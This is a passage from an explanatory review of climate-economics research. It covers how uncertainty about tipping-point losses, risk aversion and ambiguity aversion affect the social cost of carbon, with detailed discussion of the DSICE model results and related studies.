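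The same thing can happen in the tipping formula. If the widest simulated case has a weight of 99.9 percent and the remaining 0.1 percent goes to total ignorance, with every loss from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the mean rises from 10 to 10.04 percent and the variance from 0.0040 to 0.0042. With γ = 10, the variance formula then gives a J* of 12.4 percent, but the exact J* is 100 percent for any γ of 2 or more. Cai and colleagues avoid this because their worst loss is 17.75 percent. Their straight line therefore describes moderate losses and cannot be used to determine how much to pay to avoid ruin.

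Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and preferences are such that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. To illustrate the trouble with such preferences, he gave the example of an asteroid that might destroy all consumption. Under such preferences, society would have to pay trillions of dollars to deflect it, however small the probability of a hit.

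Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense to let the value of a dollar grow without limit. With an upper limit, the infinity disappears even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed distribution may justify more spending on emission cuts than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had also used a limit, which he related to the value society puts on its own survival. But the answer then depends on the limit, which nobody can measure. In the halving example, suppose a dollar can never be worth more than it is after five halvings, about a thousand times its value today. The expected value of a future dollar is then 3.6 times its value today. If the limit comes after ten halvings, the expected value is about 1,150 times today's value.

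Other economists ask whether the tail would stay fat. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg cite David Kelly and Zhuo Tan's finding that society can learn fairly fast that the worst outcomes are unlikely, because every ordinary observation is evidence against them, but may need 90 years to pin down the climate's average sensitivity. Future governments can also change course, and Jensen and Traeger's *Pricing Climate Risk* shows that this ability reduces the risk premium. Changing course helps less with an irreversible collapse, which may begin before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

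Traeger finds that the more extreme the possible outcomes, the more the risk premium depends on how much weight society gives to the distant future. Halving the rate of impatience from 1.4 to 0.7 percent raises the SCC from almost $150 to over $600 per ton of CO2, and risk makes up nearly three quarters of the higher figure. Weitzman had hoped that fat tails would instead make the debate over the discount rate unimportant.

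### When nobody knows the odds

So far the planner has been able to attach a probability to every outcome, but scientists may disagree about the probabilities for the collapse of an ice sheet. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how many people would rather bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than on one that holds red and black balls in an unknown mix, even if they can choose the color. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

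Millner, Dietz and Heal argue in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* that we may know too little about climate impacts to justify a single set of probabilities, and that the usual rules for rational choice may then be the wrong standard. Traeger instead keeps those rules, which economists often consider desirable for policy. A planner who follows them and has two credible estimates takes their average.

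The usual way to model ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2005, is to evaluate the risk under each possible probability and then evaluate the uncertainty about which probability is right. Suppose tipping would cost 20 percent of consumption, and two equally credible groups of scientists put its probability at 10 percent and 50 percent. With γ = 2, the certainty equivalent is 97.6 percent of normal consumption if the first group is right and 88.9 percent if the second is. A planner who does not mind ambiguity uses the average probability of 30 percent, and considers the prospect as bad as a sure loss of 7.0 percent. An ambiguity-averse planner treats the two certainty equivalents as a gamble and applies a higher aversion to it, which has the same effect as giving the more pessimistic group extra weight. If this aversion is 10, the equivalent sure loss rises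 to 7.8 percent.

Ambiguity aversion usually raises the carbon price, but it can also lower it. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, identify two channels. Emissions change the probability of tipping, and an ambiguity-averse planner pays more to keep that probability low. The harm from an extra ton may also differ before and after tipping. If it is smaller afterward, giving more weight to the world after tipping lowers the price.

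In their numerical model, the net effect of ambiguity aversion on the SCC is positive but small. An earlier draft, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, reports that the possibility of tipping raises the 2015 SCC by up to half, while even strong ambiguity aversion adds only about $1 per ton of CO2. They explain that tipping is unlikely in the early years, so the planner's attitude to its unknown odds has little effect.

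The size of the loss probably matters too. Lemoine and Traeger represent ambiguity aversion by applying an aversion of 9.5 or 50 to the tipping gamble, compared with 2 in the rest of the model. In the simplified tipping model, if the loss is 2 percent of consumption, raising the aversion from 2 to 9.5 increases the welfare cost of each unit of tipping probability only from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. If the loss is 10 percent, the same change increases it from 11 to 17 percent, and an aversion of 50 raises it above 350 percent. The ambiguity in their model concerns the temperature at which tipping starts, and the planner knows what the world will be like afterward. Their result is good evidence that unknown odds of crossing the threshold add little to the price, but it does not cover disagreement about J itself, where the outcomes lie further apart.

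## Simulation: the DSICE model with an uncertain damage level

Unlike the simplified tipping model, DSICE follows the economy and the climate for centuries, and its planner adjusts savings and emission cuts every year in response to what has happened so far. The model cannot be solved with a formula, so Cai and colleagues solved it numerically, first in 2013 and again in revised versions from 2015, 2017 and 2019. Their carbon prices are for emissions in 2005, in dollars per ton of carbon (tC).

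### One year at a time

Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE uses ten-year time steps, while DSICE uses one-year steps. Cai and colleagues argue that nobody would accept a policy that takes ten years to respond to an economic shock. They also found that the shorter step raises the initial carbon price by about 24 percent in a model with uncertainty. The climate equations also needed correcting, because warming in the 2008 code depended on carbon that would not reach the atmosphere until ten years later. They chose new coefficients so that, for the same emissions, the yearly model closely matches DICE's carbon and temperatures at every tenth year.

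The model describes the world in each year with nine numbers: the capital stock, the carbon in the air and in two layers of the ocean, the temperatures of the air and the ocean, productivity, its current trend, and the tipping damage J. The program starts in 2605 and works backward. For each year, and for many combinations of the nine numbers, it finds the consumption and emission cuts that give the highest Epstein–Zin welfare, assuming the best choices in every later year. Cai and colleagues report that the largest case required solving 366 billion small optimization problems, which 110,688 processor cores finished in under eight hours.

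They then ran the model 10,000 times from 2005 onward, with new random shocks each time. All the runs have the same SCC in 2005, because no shocks have occurred yet, and they diverge afterward.

Once tipping starts, J passes through five stages. The loss is one fifth of its final level in the first stage, two fifths in the second, and so on. In the main case, the four moves between stages together take 50 years on average. In one simulated path, tipping started in 2146 and the loss reached 7.74 percent after 38 years. In another, it started in 2102 and the loss took 69 years to reach 2.26 percent. The planner learns the final level as soon as tipping starts, so only the speed is uncertain after that.

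### From a century's probability to a yearly hazard

In surveys, climate scientists have estimated the chance that a system will start to tip by 2100 if the planet warms by a given amount, rather than a yearly hazard rate. Cai and colleagues averaged such estimates for eight systems, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents. The average was 25 percent for two degrees of warming since 2000, 50 percent for four degrees and 75 percent for six.

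To turn these figures into a hazard parameter, they assumed that the temperature rises in a straight line over the century. If warming reaches ΔT after 100 years, its average over the century is ΔT/2. The yearly hazard is about λ times the warming, so the hazards of all 100 years add up to 50λΔT. The probability that tipping has not started by then is exp(−50λΔT). Setting one minus this equal to the experts' probability P and solving for λ gives

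λ = −ln(1 − P)/(50ΔT)

With P = 0.5 and ΔT = 4, λ is 0.693/200, or about 0.0035, the value in the main case. Cai and colleagues set the onset temperature at one degree of warming since preindustrial times, so in a year with three degrees of warming the chance of tipping is 0.7 percent.

The value of λ that matches the surveys rises with warming, from 0.0027 at one degree to 0.0046 at six. The experts' average probability is 12.5 percent at one degree and rises by the same amount with each further degree, to 75 percent at six. With λ fixed at 0.0035, the hazard formula gives 16 percent at one degree and 65 percent at six. The main case therefore slightly overstates the danger of mild warming and understates that of severe warming. Cai and colleagues allow for this by also running the model with λ at 0.0025 and 0.0045.

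### The 2013 experiments

In the 2013 paper, ψ is the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Most of its runs set ψ to 2, which is equivalent to 0.5 in the later versions, where ψ is the elasticity itself.

In the basic runs, γ is 10, the whole loss arrives within a year, and λ is 0.00574, so more than a fifth of the simulated paths tip by 2100. The optimal tax in 2005 is $37 per tC without any danger of tipping, $54 if tipping would reduce output by a known 2.5 percent, and $135 if it would reduce output by a known 10 percent. A loss four times as large thus adds almost six times as much to the tax, $98 instead of $17. In the simplified model, the welfare loss per unit of tipping probability, L, rises by a similar factor, 6.2, from 2.8 to 17.6 percent.

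This also explains why the spread matters. In the formula for L, an uncertain loss counts as much as the average of what each possible loss would count if people knew its size in advance but not whether tipping would come. Because the price rises faster than the loss, a high outcome adds more to this average than a low one subtracts. If the price rose in proportion to the loss, the two would cancel and the spread would have no effect.

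Tipping raises the carbon tax by less when the loss is slower. When Cai and colleagues let the 10 percent loss build up over an expected 50 years, the tax fell from $135 to $86 per tC. With an expected 200 years, tipping added only about $20 to the $37 tax that applies without it.

In the first experiment with an uncertain loss, tipping reduces output by 5 percent plus or minus a spread of up to 2.5 percentage points, with the higher and lower losses equally likely. At γ = 2 the tax barely moves as the variance grows. At γ = 10 and γ = 20 it rises linearly, more steeply at 20. The simplified model shows the same pattern, with the widest spread increasing L by 1 percent at γ = 2, 8 percent at γ = 10 and 22 percent at γ = 20.

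The second experiment is a disaster case with a mean loss of 20 percent and a λ of only 0.0008. With γ = 15 and a known loss, the tax is $201 per tC. If the standard deviation of the loss is 10 points, so that the loss is either 10 or 30 percent, the tax is $521 per tC, or $142 per ton of CO2. With γ = 2, the tax stays near $67 per tC regardless of the standard deviation.

Cai and colleagues introduce this as a very unlikely event, with "about 0.1% probability of tipping until 2100." But 0.1 percent is the hazard rate for the year 2100 alone. Slightly more than 3 percent of the simulated paths had tipped by then, so tipping is still unlikely, but about thirty times more likely than they state.

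The $521 also depends almost entirely on the worse outcome. In the simplified model with γ = 15, the 30 percent loss accounts for 98 percent of L and the 10 percent loss for the rest. A planner who gave the 30 percent loss a probability of 10 percent instead of 50 percent would set a much lower tax. Cai and colleagues present the case as an example of a very high impact, not as an estimate.

### 2,430 cases in 2015

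For the 2015 version, Cai and colleagues computed the SCC for every combination of three hazard parameters, three mean losses, three relative spreads, three durations, five values of ψ and six of γ. All 2,430 cases assume that economic growth is certain. The main case has a mean loss of 5 percent, a relative spread (q) of 0.2, an expected duration of 50 years, ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10. Its SCC is $189 per tC, or about $52 per ton of CO2, even though tipping has only a 25 percent chance of starting before 2150.

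They compare the $189 with $38 in a model without tipping and conclude that the tipping risk multiplies the SCC by five. But the $38 comes from a run with ψ = 0.5, while the $189 comes from a run with ψ = 1.5. In another table in the same paper, the SCC without tipping is $94 at ψ = 1.5. The tipping risk therefore doubles the SCC, and the rest of the difference comes from the planner's greater willingness to shift consumption to later dates when ψ is higher.

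The table gives the SCC in dollars per tC for some cases with ψ = 1.5. In each pair, the first figure is for a known loss (q = 0) and the second is for the widest spread (q = 0.4).

| Mean final loss | Hazard parameter λ | Expected duration | γ = 0.5 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0025 | 5 years | 128 → 128 | 131 → 134 | 135 → 142 |
| 2.5% | 0.0045 | 5 years | 147 → 147 | 150 → 155 | 154 → 164 |
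| 10% | 0.0025 | 200 years | 170 → 171 | 195 → 224 | 230 → 343 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 5 years | 260 → 261 | 364 → 467 | 482 → 722 |
| 10% | 0.0045 | 5 years | 369 → 370 | 480 → 586 | 584 → 817 |

At γ = 10, the widest spread adds $3 to $5 to the social cost of carbon when the mean loss is 2.5 percent. When the mean loss is 10 percent, it adds $29 if the loss takes 200 years to arrive and more than $100 if it takes five years. At γ = 0.5, it never adds more than $1.

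The simplified model predicts the size of the effect well at γ = 10. In the fourth row, the SCC exceeds the $94 without tipping by $270 when the loss is known and by $373 when it is uncertain, an increase of 38 percent. The simplified model gave 39 percent for the same gamble. At γ = 20 it overstates the effect. L would rise by 144 percent, but the tipping component of the SCC rises by only 62 percent. One likely reason is that the planner in DSICE cuts emissions more when tipping is a more serious threat, and these cuts lower the hazard in later years.

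Cai and colleagues found the SCC linear in q in all 2,430 cases, but each case has only three values of q (0, 0.2 and 0.4) and no variance exceeds 0.004, so mild curvature could easily go unnoticed. With γ = 20 and a mean loss of 10 percent, the curvature in the simplified model would put the middle point of the fourth row about $16 below a straight line from $482 to $722, a deviation of less than 3 percent. A straight line describes the results well for spreads of this size, but the simulations do not test wider ones.

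### Adding uncertain growth

The 2013 version already had mild, temporary booms and slumps. They made the tax vary with a standard deviation of only 1.7 percent, and Cai and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty from the two sources simply added up.

The growth shocks in the 2015 version are larger, and some persist for years. Cai and colleagues chose them so that simulated consumption per person fluctuates as it did in the United States from 1930 to 2008, when its yearly growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With γ = 10 and no tipping, this risk lowers the SCC from $94 to $61 per tC if ψ is 1.5 and raises it from $37 to $61 if ψ is 0.5. The formula for the risk-adjusted discount rate r* also implies that the effect changes sign, at ψ = 1, and in the simulations it does so somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25.

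With tipping and growth risk together, the main case has an SCC of $125 per tC, compared with $61 with growth risk alone and $189 with tipping alone. If the final loss is known to be 5 percent, the SCC is $116, so the relative spread of 0.2 adds only $9, or about $2.50 per ton of CO2. The spread is still important when the loss is large and happens quickly. With λ = 0.0045, a mean loss of 10 percent and an expected duration of five years, raising the relative spread q from 0 to 0.4 lifts the SCC from $274 to $354.

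With tipping risk alone, greater risk aversion (a higher γ) always raises the SCC, but adding growth risk can reverse this. With both risks and ψ = 1.5, raising γ from 2 to 10 lowers the SCC from $155 to $116 in the main case with a known loss, because a more risk-averse planner reacts more strongly to the uncertainty about growth. The tipping risk outweighs this effect only in the case with the large, fast and uncertain loss, where the SCC rises from $331 to $354. With ψ = 0.5, a higher γ raises the SCC in every case that Cai and colleagues report. Estimating how much risk aversion adds to the SCC therefore requires choosing ψ as well as γ.

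Uncertain growth also makes the future SCC uncertain. In the main case, the SCC in 2100 has a 98 percent chance of lying between $100 and $1,700 per tC. There is about a 7 percent chance that emissions will have reached zero by then, so that a higher carbon price cannot reduce them further.

### What changed in 2017 and 2019

The 2017 version has the same structure and almost the same headline numbers. In the main case, the SCC is $188 per tC with tipping alone and $124 with both risks. Cai and colleagues now compare the $188 with $94, the SCC without tipping at the same ψ, and describe it as twice as high instead of five times.

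They also analyzed discount rates in a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. They calculated the single yearly rate at which the present value of the expected extra damage from a ton equals the SCC. This rate is 3.7 percent without tipping and 2.4 percent with it, while the return on capital stays at about 2.7 percent. They take the lower rate as a sign that part of the higher SCC reflects a demand for insurance. However, the result covers the whole risk from tipping and does not isolate the effect of the spread of the final loss.

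Some individual cases changed considerably. The table compares the two versions for ψ = 1.5, γ = 10 and a mean loss of 10 percent, in dollars per tC, with q rising from 0 to 0.4.

| Case | 2015 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0025, 200 years | 195 → 224 | 195 → 224 |
| λ = 0.0045, 200 years | 259 → 306 | 259 → 304 |
| λ = 0.0025, 5 years | 364 → 467 | 349 → 413 |
| λ = 0.0045, 5 years | 480 → 586 | 418 → 462 |
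| λ = 0.0045, 5 years, with growth risk | 274 → 354 | 314 → 438 |

The two versions agree in the slow cases. In the fast cases, the premium for the spread fell from $103 to $64 and from $106 to $44 without growth risk, but rose from $80 to $124 with it. Uncertain growth therefore makes the spread less important in the earlier version and more important in the later one. In the main case with both risks, the spread added $9 in 2015 and nothing in 2017, when the SCC was $124 with or without it.

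A known loss of 2.5 percent that takes 200 years to arrive should have little effect on the SCC. With ψ = 0.5 and λ = 0.0025, it gave an SCC of $39 in 2015, just above the $37 without tipping. Oddly, it gave $59 in 2017, although the figure without tipping was still $37.

Cai and colleagues do not explain these differences in their discussion of the results. Numerical error is one possible cause. They checked their code by removing all randomness and comparing the solution with that of a standard method, and the two agreed to at least three digits. This check cannot reveal errors that arise only when risk is large, which is where the versions differ most. Until somebody reproduces the fast cases, the safest estimate is that a wide spread around a 10 percent loss adds between $40 and $125 per tC.

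The general pattern is more robust than the amounts. In both versions, the spread matters little when the mean loss is small and much more when the loss is large and γ is high. For the fast case with growth risk, the 2017 version gives an SCC of $314, $372 and $438 at the three values of q. The premium thus grows by a factor of 2.1 when the variance doubles, close to the factor of 2.08 in the simplified model.

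Cai and Lontzek published the model in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. In the 2015 abstract, Cai and colleagues wrote that economic and climate risks "substantially increased" the SCC. They changed this to the more cautious "substantially affected" in 2017, and the 2019 abstract has the same wording. The change fits the finding that growth risk can lower the SCC.

### The remark about research

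Cai and colleagues suggest twice in the 2015 version that DSICE could guide the choice of research, once in the introduction and once beside a graph of the SCC against the variance. On the graph, research that reduces the variance lowers the SCC along the line. They call this fall in the SCC the "horizontal difference," but it is the vertical difference, because the variance is on the horizontal axis.

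Cai and colleagues left the idea for future studies. In the 2017 version, they removed the remark from the introduction but kept it beside the graph, again leaving the idea for further research. Neither version lists possible studies, their costs, or how much each would narrow the spread, so the model cannot rank studies by cost-effectiveness.

Even with such a list, the design of DSICE would be an obstacle, because the model has only one stylized tipping element. Its hazard is an average over eight systems, and its expected duration of 50 years represents processes that take from ten years to more than three hundred. Its final loss comes from economists' guesses about catastrophes in general. But scientists study particular systems. A better model of the Greenland ice sheet would change the hazard, duration and loss for Greenland only, and DSICE cannot represent that change separately. In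 these versions, one tipping event also cannot set off another, although Cai, Lenton and Lontzek modeled multiple interacting tipping points in 2016.

The model also does not let the planner learn about the loss before tipping. The planner considers the same three possible values of J every year until tipping starts, and then learns the true one for free, too late to prevent the loss. No run includes a study that changes policy before tipping. The runs with q = 0.4 and q = 0 describe two societies with different beliefs from the start, and the society with q = 0 is certain that the loss will equal the mean. A real study might instead find that the loss will be 2.25 or 17.75 percent, and these two findings would move the carbon price in opposite directions. The difference between the two runs is also a difference in the carbon price, not the welfare that society gains from knowing more.

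## Simulation: how much of the effect is risk and how much is expected damage

In the main case of DSICE, the possibility of tipping raises the SCC from $94 to $189 per tC. Part of this increase comes from higher expected damage rather than risk, because the possibility of tipping raises the average loss. The SCC would therefore rise even if society cared only about averages.

In 2021 three economists proposed a way to separate the effect of risk from the effect of expected damage. They compute the SCC for three worlds. The first has no tipping point, and the second tips at an unknown temperature. The third has no randomness, and its damage at each temperature equals the average damage in the second world. The SCC in the third world minus the SCC in the first is the effect of higher average damage. The SCC in the second world minus the SCC in the third is the effect of risk alone, which they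 call pure risk.

### A correction of second order

A model with a single period explains why they expected pure risk to matter little. Suppose tipping has probability p and costs an amount D, so that its average cost is pD. If the world does not tip, people are better off than average by pD. If it tips, they are worse off by (1−p)D. These surprises average zero, and their variance is p(1−p)D². Expanding welfare in powers of the surprise, as in the derivation of J*, gives

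SCC ≈ increase in average damage per ton + (γ/2C) × increase in variance per ton

where C is average consumption. If one ton raises p by a small amount p′, it raises average tipping damage by p′D and the variance by p′(1−2p)D². The effect on average damage is therefore proportional to the loss, while the effect of risk is proportional to its square. Halving the loss halves the one and quarters the other. The three economists prove that this holds even though the planner chooses different emission cuts in each world.

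If J is the loss as a share of consumption, pure risk adds a fraction γ(1−2p)J/2 to the part of the SCC that comes from average tipping damage. When the probability of tipping, p, is small, this fraction is about γJ/2. Risk then adds 5 percent if the loss is 5 percent and γ = 2, and 50 percent if the loss is 10 percent and γ = 10.

The simulation uses a model of the DICE family with many periods. The planner knows that the tipping point lies between 0.8 and 7 degrees of warming and considers every temperature in that range equally likely. Reaching two degrees thus carries a 19 percent chance of tipping. Unlike in DSICE, a temperature the world has already reached without tipping is safe. Tipping permanently reduces output by a share J, which ranges from 0 to 50 percent across runs. If J is 10 percent, the expected loss from tipping is 1.9 percent of output at two degrees and 5.2 percent at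 four.

With standard preferences and γ = 2, a tipping loss of 10 percent triples the SCC from $34 to $103 per ton of CO2. The run with average damage gives $97, so pure risk accounts for only $6, or 6 percent of the total. Risk therefore increases the $63 that average tipping damage adds by just under 10 percent, very close to γJ/2.

Epstein–Zin preferences allow a much higher γ, and risk then matters more. For a loss of 10 percent, average damage accounts for 90 percent of the SCC up to γ = 4, but only 60 percent at γ = 15. For a loss of 40 percent and γ = 5, it accounts for just 20 percent. Changing ψ or the rate of impatience changes the SCC a great deal but leaves these shares almost the same, because the SCC with average damage changes in the same way. The three economists conclude that risk contributes less than 10 percent as long as the loss is below 10 percent and γ is below 10.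 This range for γ is slightly too wide, since their own results for a 10 percent loss put the limit at about 4.

These results explain what economists call the risk aversion puzzle. Several teams had found that raising γ barely changes the SCC, even with Epstein–Zin preferences and a tipping point, but the losses in their models were small. In one, a collapse of the Atlantic currents reduced output by less than 4.5 percent. For a loss of 5 percent, pure risk makes up about 0.5 percent of the SCC at γ = 1, so multiplying γ by 20 raises the SCC by less than 10 percent. For a loss of 50 percent, pure risk makes up about 30 percent at γ = 1, and the same increase in γ multiplies the SCC by almost seven.

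### The same split in DSICE

In the 2021 study, the planner knows the damage level J in each run and is uncertain only about whether and when the world tips. The pure risk part of the SCC there therefore excludes the premium for uncertain damage. DSICE includes both kinds of uncertainty, and its published cases allow a rough split of the SCC into three parts. At γ = 0.5 the planner is nearly indifferent to risk, so the SCC is close to what average damage alone would justify. Raising γ to 10 while the loss is known adds the effect of the risk of tipping. Raising the relative spread q to 0.4 then adds the effect of uncertainty about J. The table shows this split for ψ = 1.5, using the 2015 version of DSICE, in dollars per tC.

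| Mean loss, λ, duration | Average damage | Risk of tipping | Uncertain J | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, 0.0025, 5 years | 128 | 3 | 3 | 134 |
| 2.5%, 0.0045, 5 years | 147 | 3 | 5 | 155 |
| 10%, 0.0025, 200 years | 170 | 25 | 29 | 224 |
| 10%, 0.0025, 5 years | 260 | 104 | 103 | 467 |
| 10%, 0.0045, 5 years | 369 | 111 | 106 | 586 |

In DSICE, average damage accounts for $260 of $364, or 71 percent, when a known loss of 10 percent arrives in about five years (λ = 0.0025). The share is 98 percent for a known loss of 2.5 percent. For a 10 percent loss, the 2021 model gives 90 percent at γ = 4 and 60 percent at γ = 15, and linear interpolation gives 74 percent at γ = 10. The two models give similar shares when the loss and γ match, although they treat the hazard differently. Cai, Judd and Lontzek stressed cases with large losses and a high γ, while the three economists considered 10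 percent to be near the top of the usual range.

Uncertainty about J adds about as much as the risk of tipping itself. The second-order formula would give a smaller increase, because a q of 0.4 raises the average squared loss, and with it pure risk, by only 40 percent. In the exact formula for L, the welfare loss per unit of tipping probability, the uncertainty raises pure risk by about 90 percent at γ = 10 and a mean loss of 10 percent, because the worst outcome has so much weight. In the 2017 version of DSICE, the effect is smaller in the fast cases.

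In the main case, with a mean loss of 5 percent and a q of 0.2, tipping adds $95 per tC to the SCC. If this amount splits in the same proportions as L, about $68 comes from average damage, $21 from the risk of tipping and $6 from uncertainty about J. The $6 is 3 percent of the SCC, and it is the only part that research into J could remove without changing the mean.

A wider spread of losses would matter more. Suppose γ is 5 and there is a 10 percent chance of losing 40 percent and a 90 percent chance of losing 6.7 percent, so the average loss is 10 percent. L is then 24 percent, compared with 13 percent if the loss is known to be 10 percent. The risk premium can therefore be large at a moderate γ if the planner considers a 40 percent loss unlikely but possible.

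### Different kinds of tipping and several at once

Lemoine and Traeger designed their tipping model differently. The planner does not know the threshold temperature and learns about it by seeing which temperatures the world reaches without tipping. Each run has one of four possible consequences:

- The long-run warming from a doubling of CO2 rises from 3 to 6 degrees.
- Damage becomes a cubic function of temperature.
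- The atmosphere loses CO2 75 percent more slowly.
- A release of methane adds 1.5 watts of heating per square meter.

The change in warming affects policy most, and the slower loss of CO2 affects it least. Later emission cuts can still reduce the damage, so none of these consequences is a fixed J.

The planner in this model is uncertain about the threshold and small yearly fluctuations in temperature, but knows which consequence will follow tipping. Comparing the four runs therefore captures only the modeler's uncertainty about damage. The reported increase in the SCC comes from comparing runs with and without a tipping point, so it includes the effects of both higher average damage and risk. With the model's γ of 2, the formula γJ/2 implies that pure risk contributes only a tenth as much as average tipping damage, even if tipping reduces output by as much as 10 percent. Most of the increase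 therefore probably reflects average damage.

A model with several tipping points has a wider range of possible losses. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* adds five to DSICE: reorganization of the Atlantic currents, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a more persistent El Niño. The final losses range from 5 percent of output for West Antarctica to 15 percent for the Atlantic currents, and all five together would reduce output by 38 percent. Because tipping is unlikely and slow, the expected loss is only 0.53 percent of output in 2100 and 1.89 percent in 2200.

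In their main result, the SCC in 2010 rises almost eightfold, from $15 to $116 per ton of CO2. Their runs with other preferences show that the rise has several causes. The table is in dollars per ton of CO2.

| Preferences | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = 0.69, γ = 1.45 (standard, as in DICE) | 15 | 28 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 0.67 (standard) | 36 | 104 |
| ψ = 1.5, γ = 3.066 | 36 | 116 |
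| ψ = 1.5, γ = 10 | 36 | 146 |

Raising ψ alone lifts the SCC from $15 to $36. Adding the tipping points while keeping risk aversion low lifts it to $104, and raising γ to 3.066 brings it to $116. Risk aversion thus accounts for about a tenth of the total, in line with the 2021 study's result for moderate γ. At γ = 10, its share is 29 percent.

The final loss from each tipping point is fixed within a run. Cai and colleagues varied these losses and the transition times only between runs, which gave a social cost of carbon between $50 and $166. The total loss is uncertain only because the planner doesn't know which systems will tip or when. No run separates the effect of the spread in total loss from the effect of its average.

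Interaction between tipping points raises the average SCC only slightly, from $109 to $116, but it changes how the SCC responds to a tipping event. In a model with one tipping point, the SCC drops as soon as tipping starts. With five interacting tipping points, the start of Greenland's collapse raises the SCC because it makes a collapse of the Atlantic currents more likely, and society still has time to try to prevent that. If the Atlantic currents tip first, the SCC falls sharply.

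Greenland also shows how much the timing of a loss matters. It has the highest hazard rate of the five tipping points, but its transition takes 1,500 years in the main case, so discounting removes most of the eventual 10 percent loss. In the 2025 review, Cai cites Nordhaus's 2019 finding that Greenland's disintegration adds little to the SCC, and considers it consistent with the five-point model if the tipping points do not interact.

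### Prices that change as news arrives

In DSICE the planner learns J all at once when tipping starts. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, let information arrive little by little. Their model is a tree with branches at 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. At each branch the planner learns more about how fragile the climate and the economy are, and chooses emission cuts before knowing the next piece of news. They split the resulting price with the asset-pricing rule:

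price = sum over dates of (E[m] × E[D]) + sum over dates of cov(m, D)

Here D is the damage that one ton does at a later date, and m is the value today of an extra dollar at that date. The first sum is average damage, discounted at the risk-free interest rate, and the second is the risk premium. This method splits the price into these two parts using a single solution of the model, whereas the 2021 study also solved a second model with average damage.

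In an earlier version, *Applying Asset Pricing Theory to Calibrate the Price of Climate Risk*, Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2016) raised γ until the model matched the historical gap between the returns on shares and bonds, while holding the interest rate at about 2.74 percent. This raised the carbon price from $38 to over $55 per ton of CO2. They had chosen the tipping parameters to bring the price near the US government's figure of $40, so the increase is more informative than the price level.

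Damage after tipping is random in this model, as in DSICE, but it is combined with other risks. Each simulation draws the amount of warming, the damage per degree, whether a tipping point occurs and how large the resulting loss is. Daniel and colleagues then rank the simulations by final damage and describe them all with one number, the degree of fragility. Changing the spread of tipping losses would change the distribution of fragility, but no published result shows the effect of doing so while holding the average loss constant.

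Daniel and colleagues also use a distribution of tipping losses with a long tail. Tipping multiplies consumption by e^(−x), where x follows a gamma distribution. In one of the settings they plot, x averages 0.1 and tipping reduces consumption by about 9 percent on average. In the simplified tipping model with γ = 10, this uncertain loss gives an L of 100 percent, compared with 15 percent for a known loss of the same average size. L is infinite when γ is 11 or more. They avoid this because they average the damage within each group of simulations, such as the worst 1 percent, before the planner takes it into account. Their risk premium therefore depends partly on how finely they divide the worst outcomes.

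The carbon price in the 2019 model starts high, usually rises briefly and then declines. Daniel and colleagues give two reasons. First, early cuts are valuable as insurance because the planner does not know when bad news will come, and bad news that arrives late is harder to act on. This insurance loses value as the uncertainty resolves. Second, technical progress makes cutting emissions cheaper, and without it the price path is flatter. Allowing several tipping points makes the decline steeper.

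In *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen dispute the decline. They argue that damage is proportional to economic activity, so the carbon price should grow with the economy, and that gradual learning about damage only slows the rise. The two sides agree that resolving uncertainty pushes the price down over time but disagree about whether economic growth outweighs this effect. The tree is also limited for studying research because news arrives on a fixed schedule, so the planner cannot pay to learn sooner.

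In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) come closer to modeling a society that does not know how much damage lies past a threshold. In their model, damage follows a known curve up to a certain amount of warming. Beyond that, a random event reveals how steeply damage will rise. Until the event, observing damage gives no information about this steepness, and a long wait for the event counts as good news. They caution that the model is too simple to represent actual climate tipping points.

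The planner in this model also distrusts the probabilities. Barnett and colleagues combine nine models of how much emitted carbon stays in the air with 16 models of how temperature responds, which gives 144 possible responses to an emission, and then add several damage curves. A cautious planner gives the worse combinations more weight than the evidence alone supports. One of their calculations separates the contributions of carbon, temperature and damage uncertainty to the SCC. The damage part reflects uncertainty about the shape of the damage curve and the planner's distrust of the models, and it does not isolate the variance of a permanent loss J.

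Later slides by Barnett, Brock and colleagues, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, Climate* (2026), list 20 damage curves alongside the 144 climate responses. Their accompanying paper, *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (2026), adds a social value of research and development, which they compute in the same way as the SCC. It measures the value of innovation in the economy, not the value of a better estimate of climate damage.

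### Learning, and disagreement among models

Modelers can now include many more sources of uncertainty than DICE could, but seldom all at once. Cai reports that a newer method can solve DSICE on a desktop computer if the model is simplified to have only one kind of risk and no Epstein–Zin preferences. The full model still requires the year-by-year calculation that Cai, Judd and Lontzek ran on a supercomputer. This makes it hard to vary the spread of J in a model with growth risk, several tipping points and a high γ.

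Learning is a further difficulty. Cai describes models in which planners start with a range of beliefs about an uncertain quantity and narrow it as data arrive, an idea Ivan Rudik applied to climate damage in 2020. Data on damage from gradual warming do accumulate this way. For damage after a tipping point, the assumption of Barnett and colleagues is more realistic, since nobody can observe the cost of a collapsed ice sheet before it collapses. Narrowing the range for J before then would require studies, which a model would need to represent explicitly. Cai's list of future tasks includes finer regional detail, new computing methods and carbon removal, but not the valuation of such studies.

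When economists cannot agree on probabilities, some have stopped looking for a risk premium and instead choose the policy with the least regret. A policy's regret in a given world is the welfare lost by not choosing the best policy for that world.

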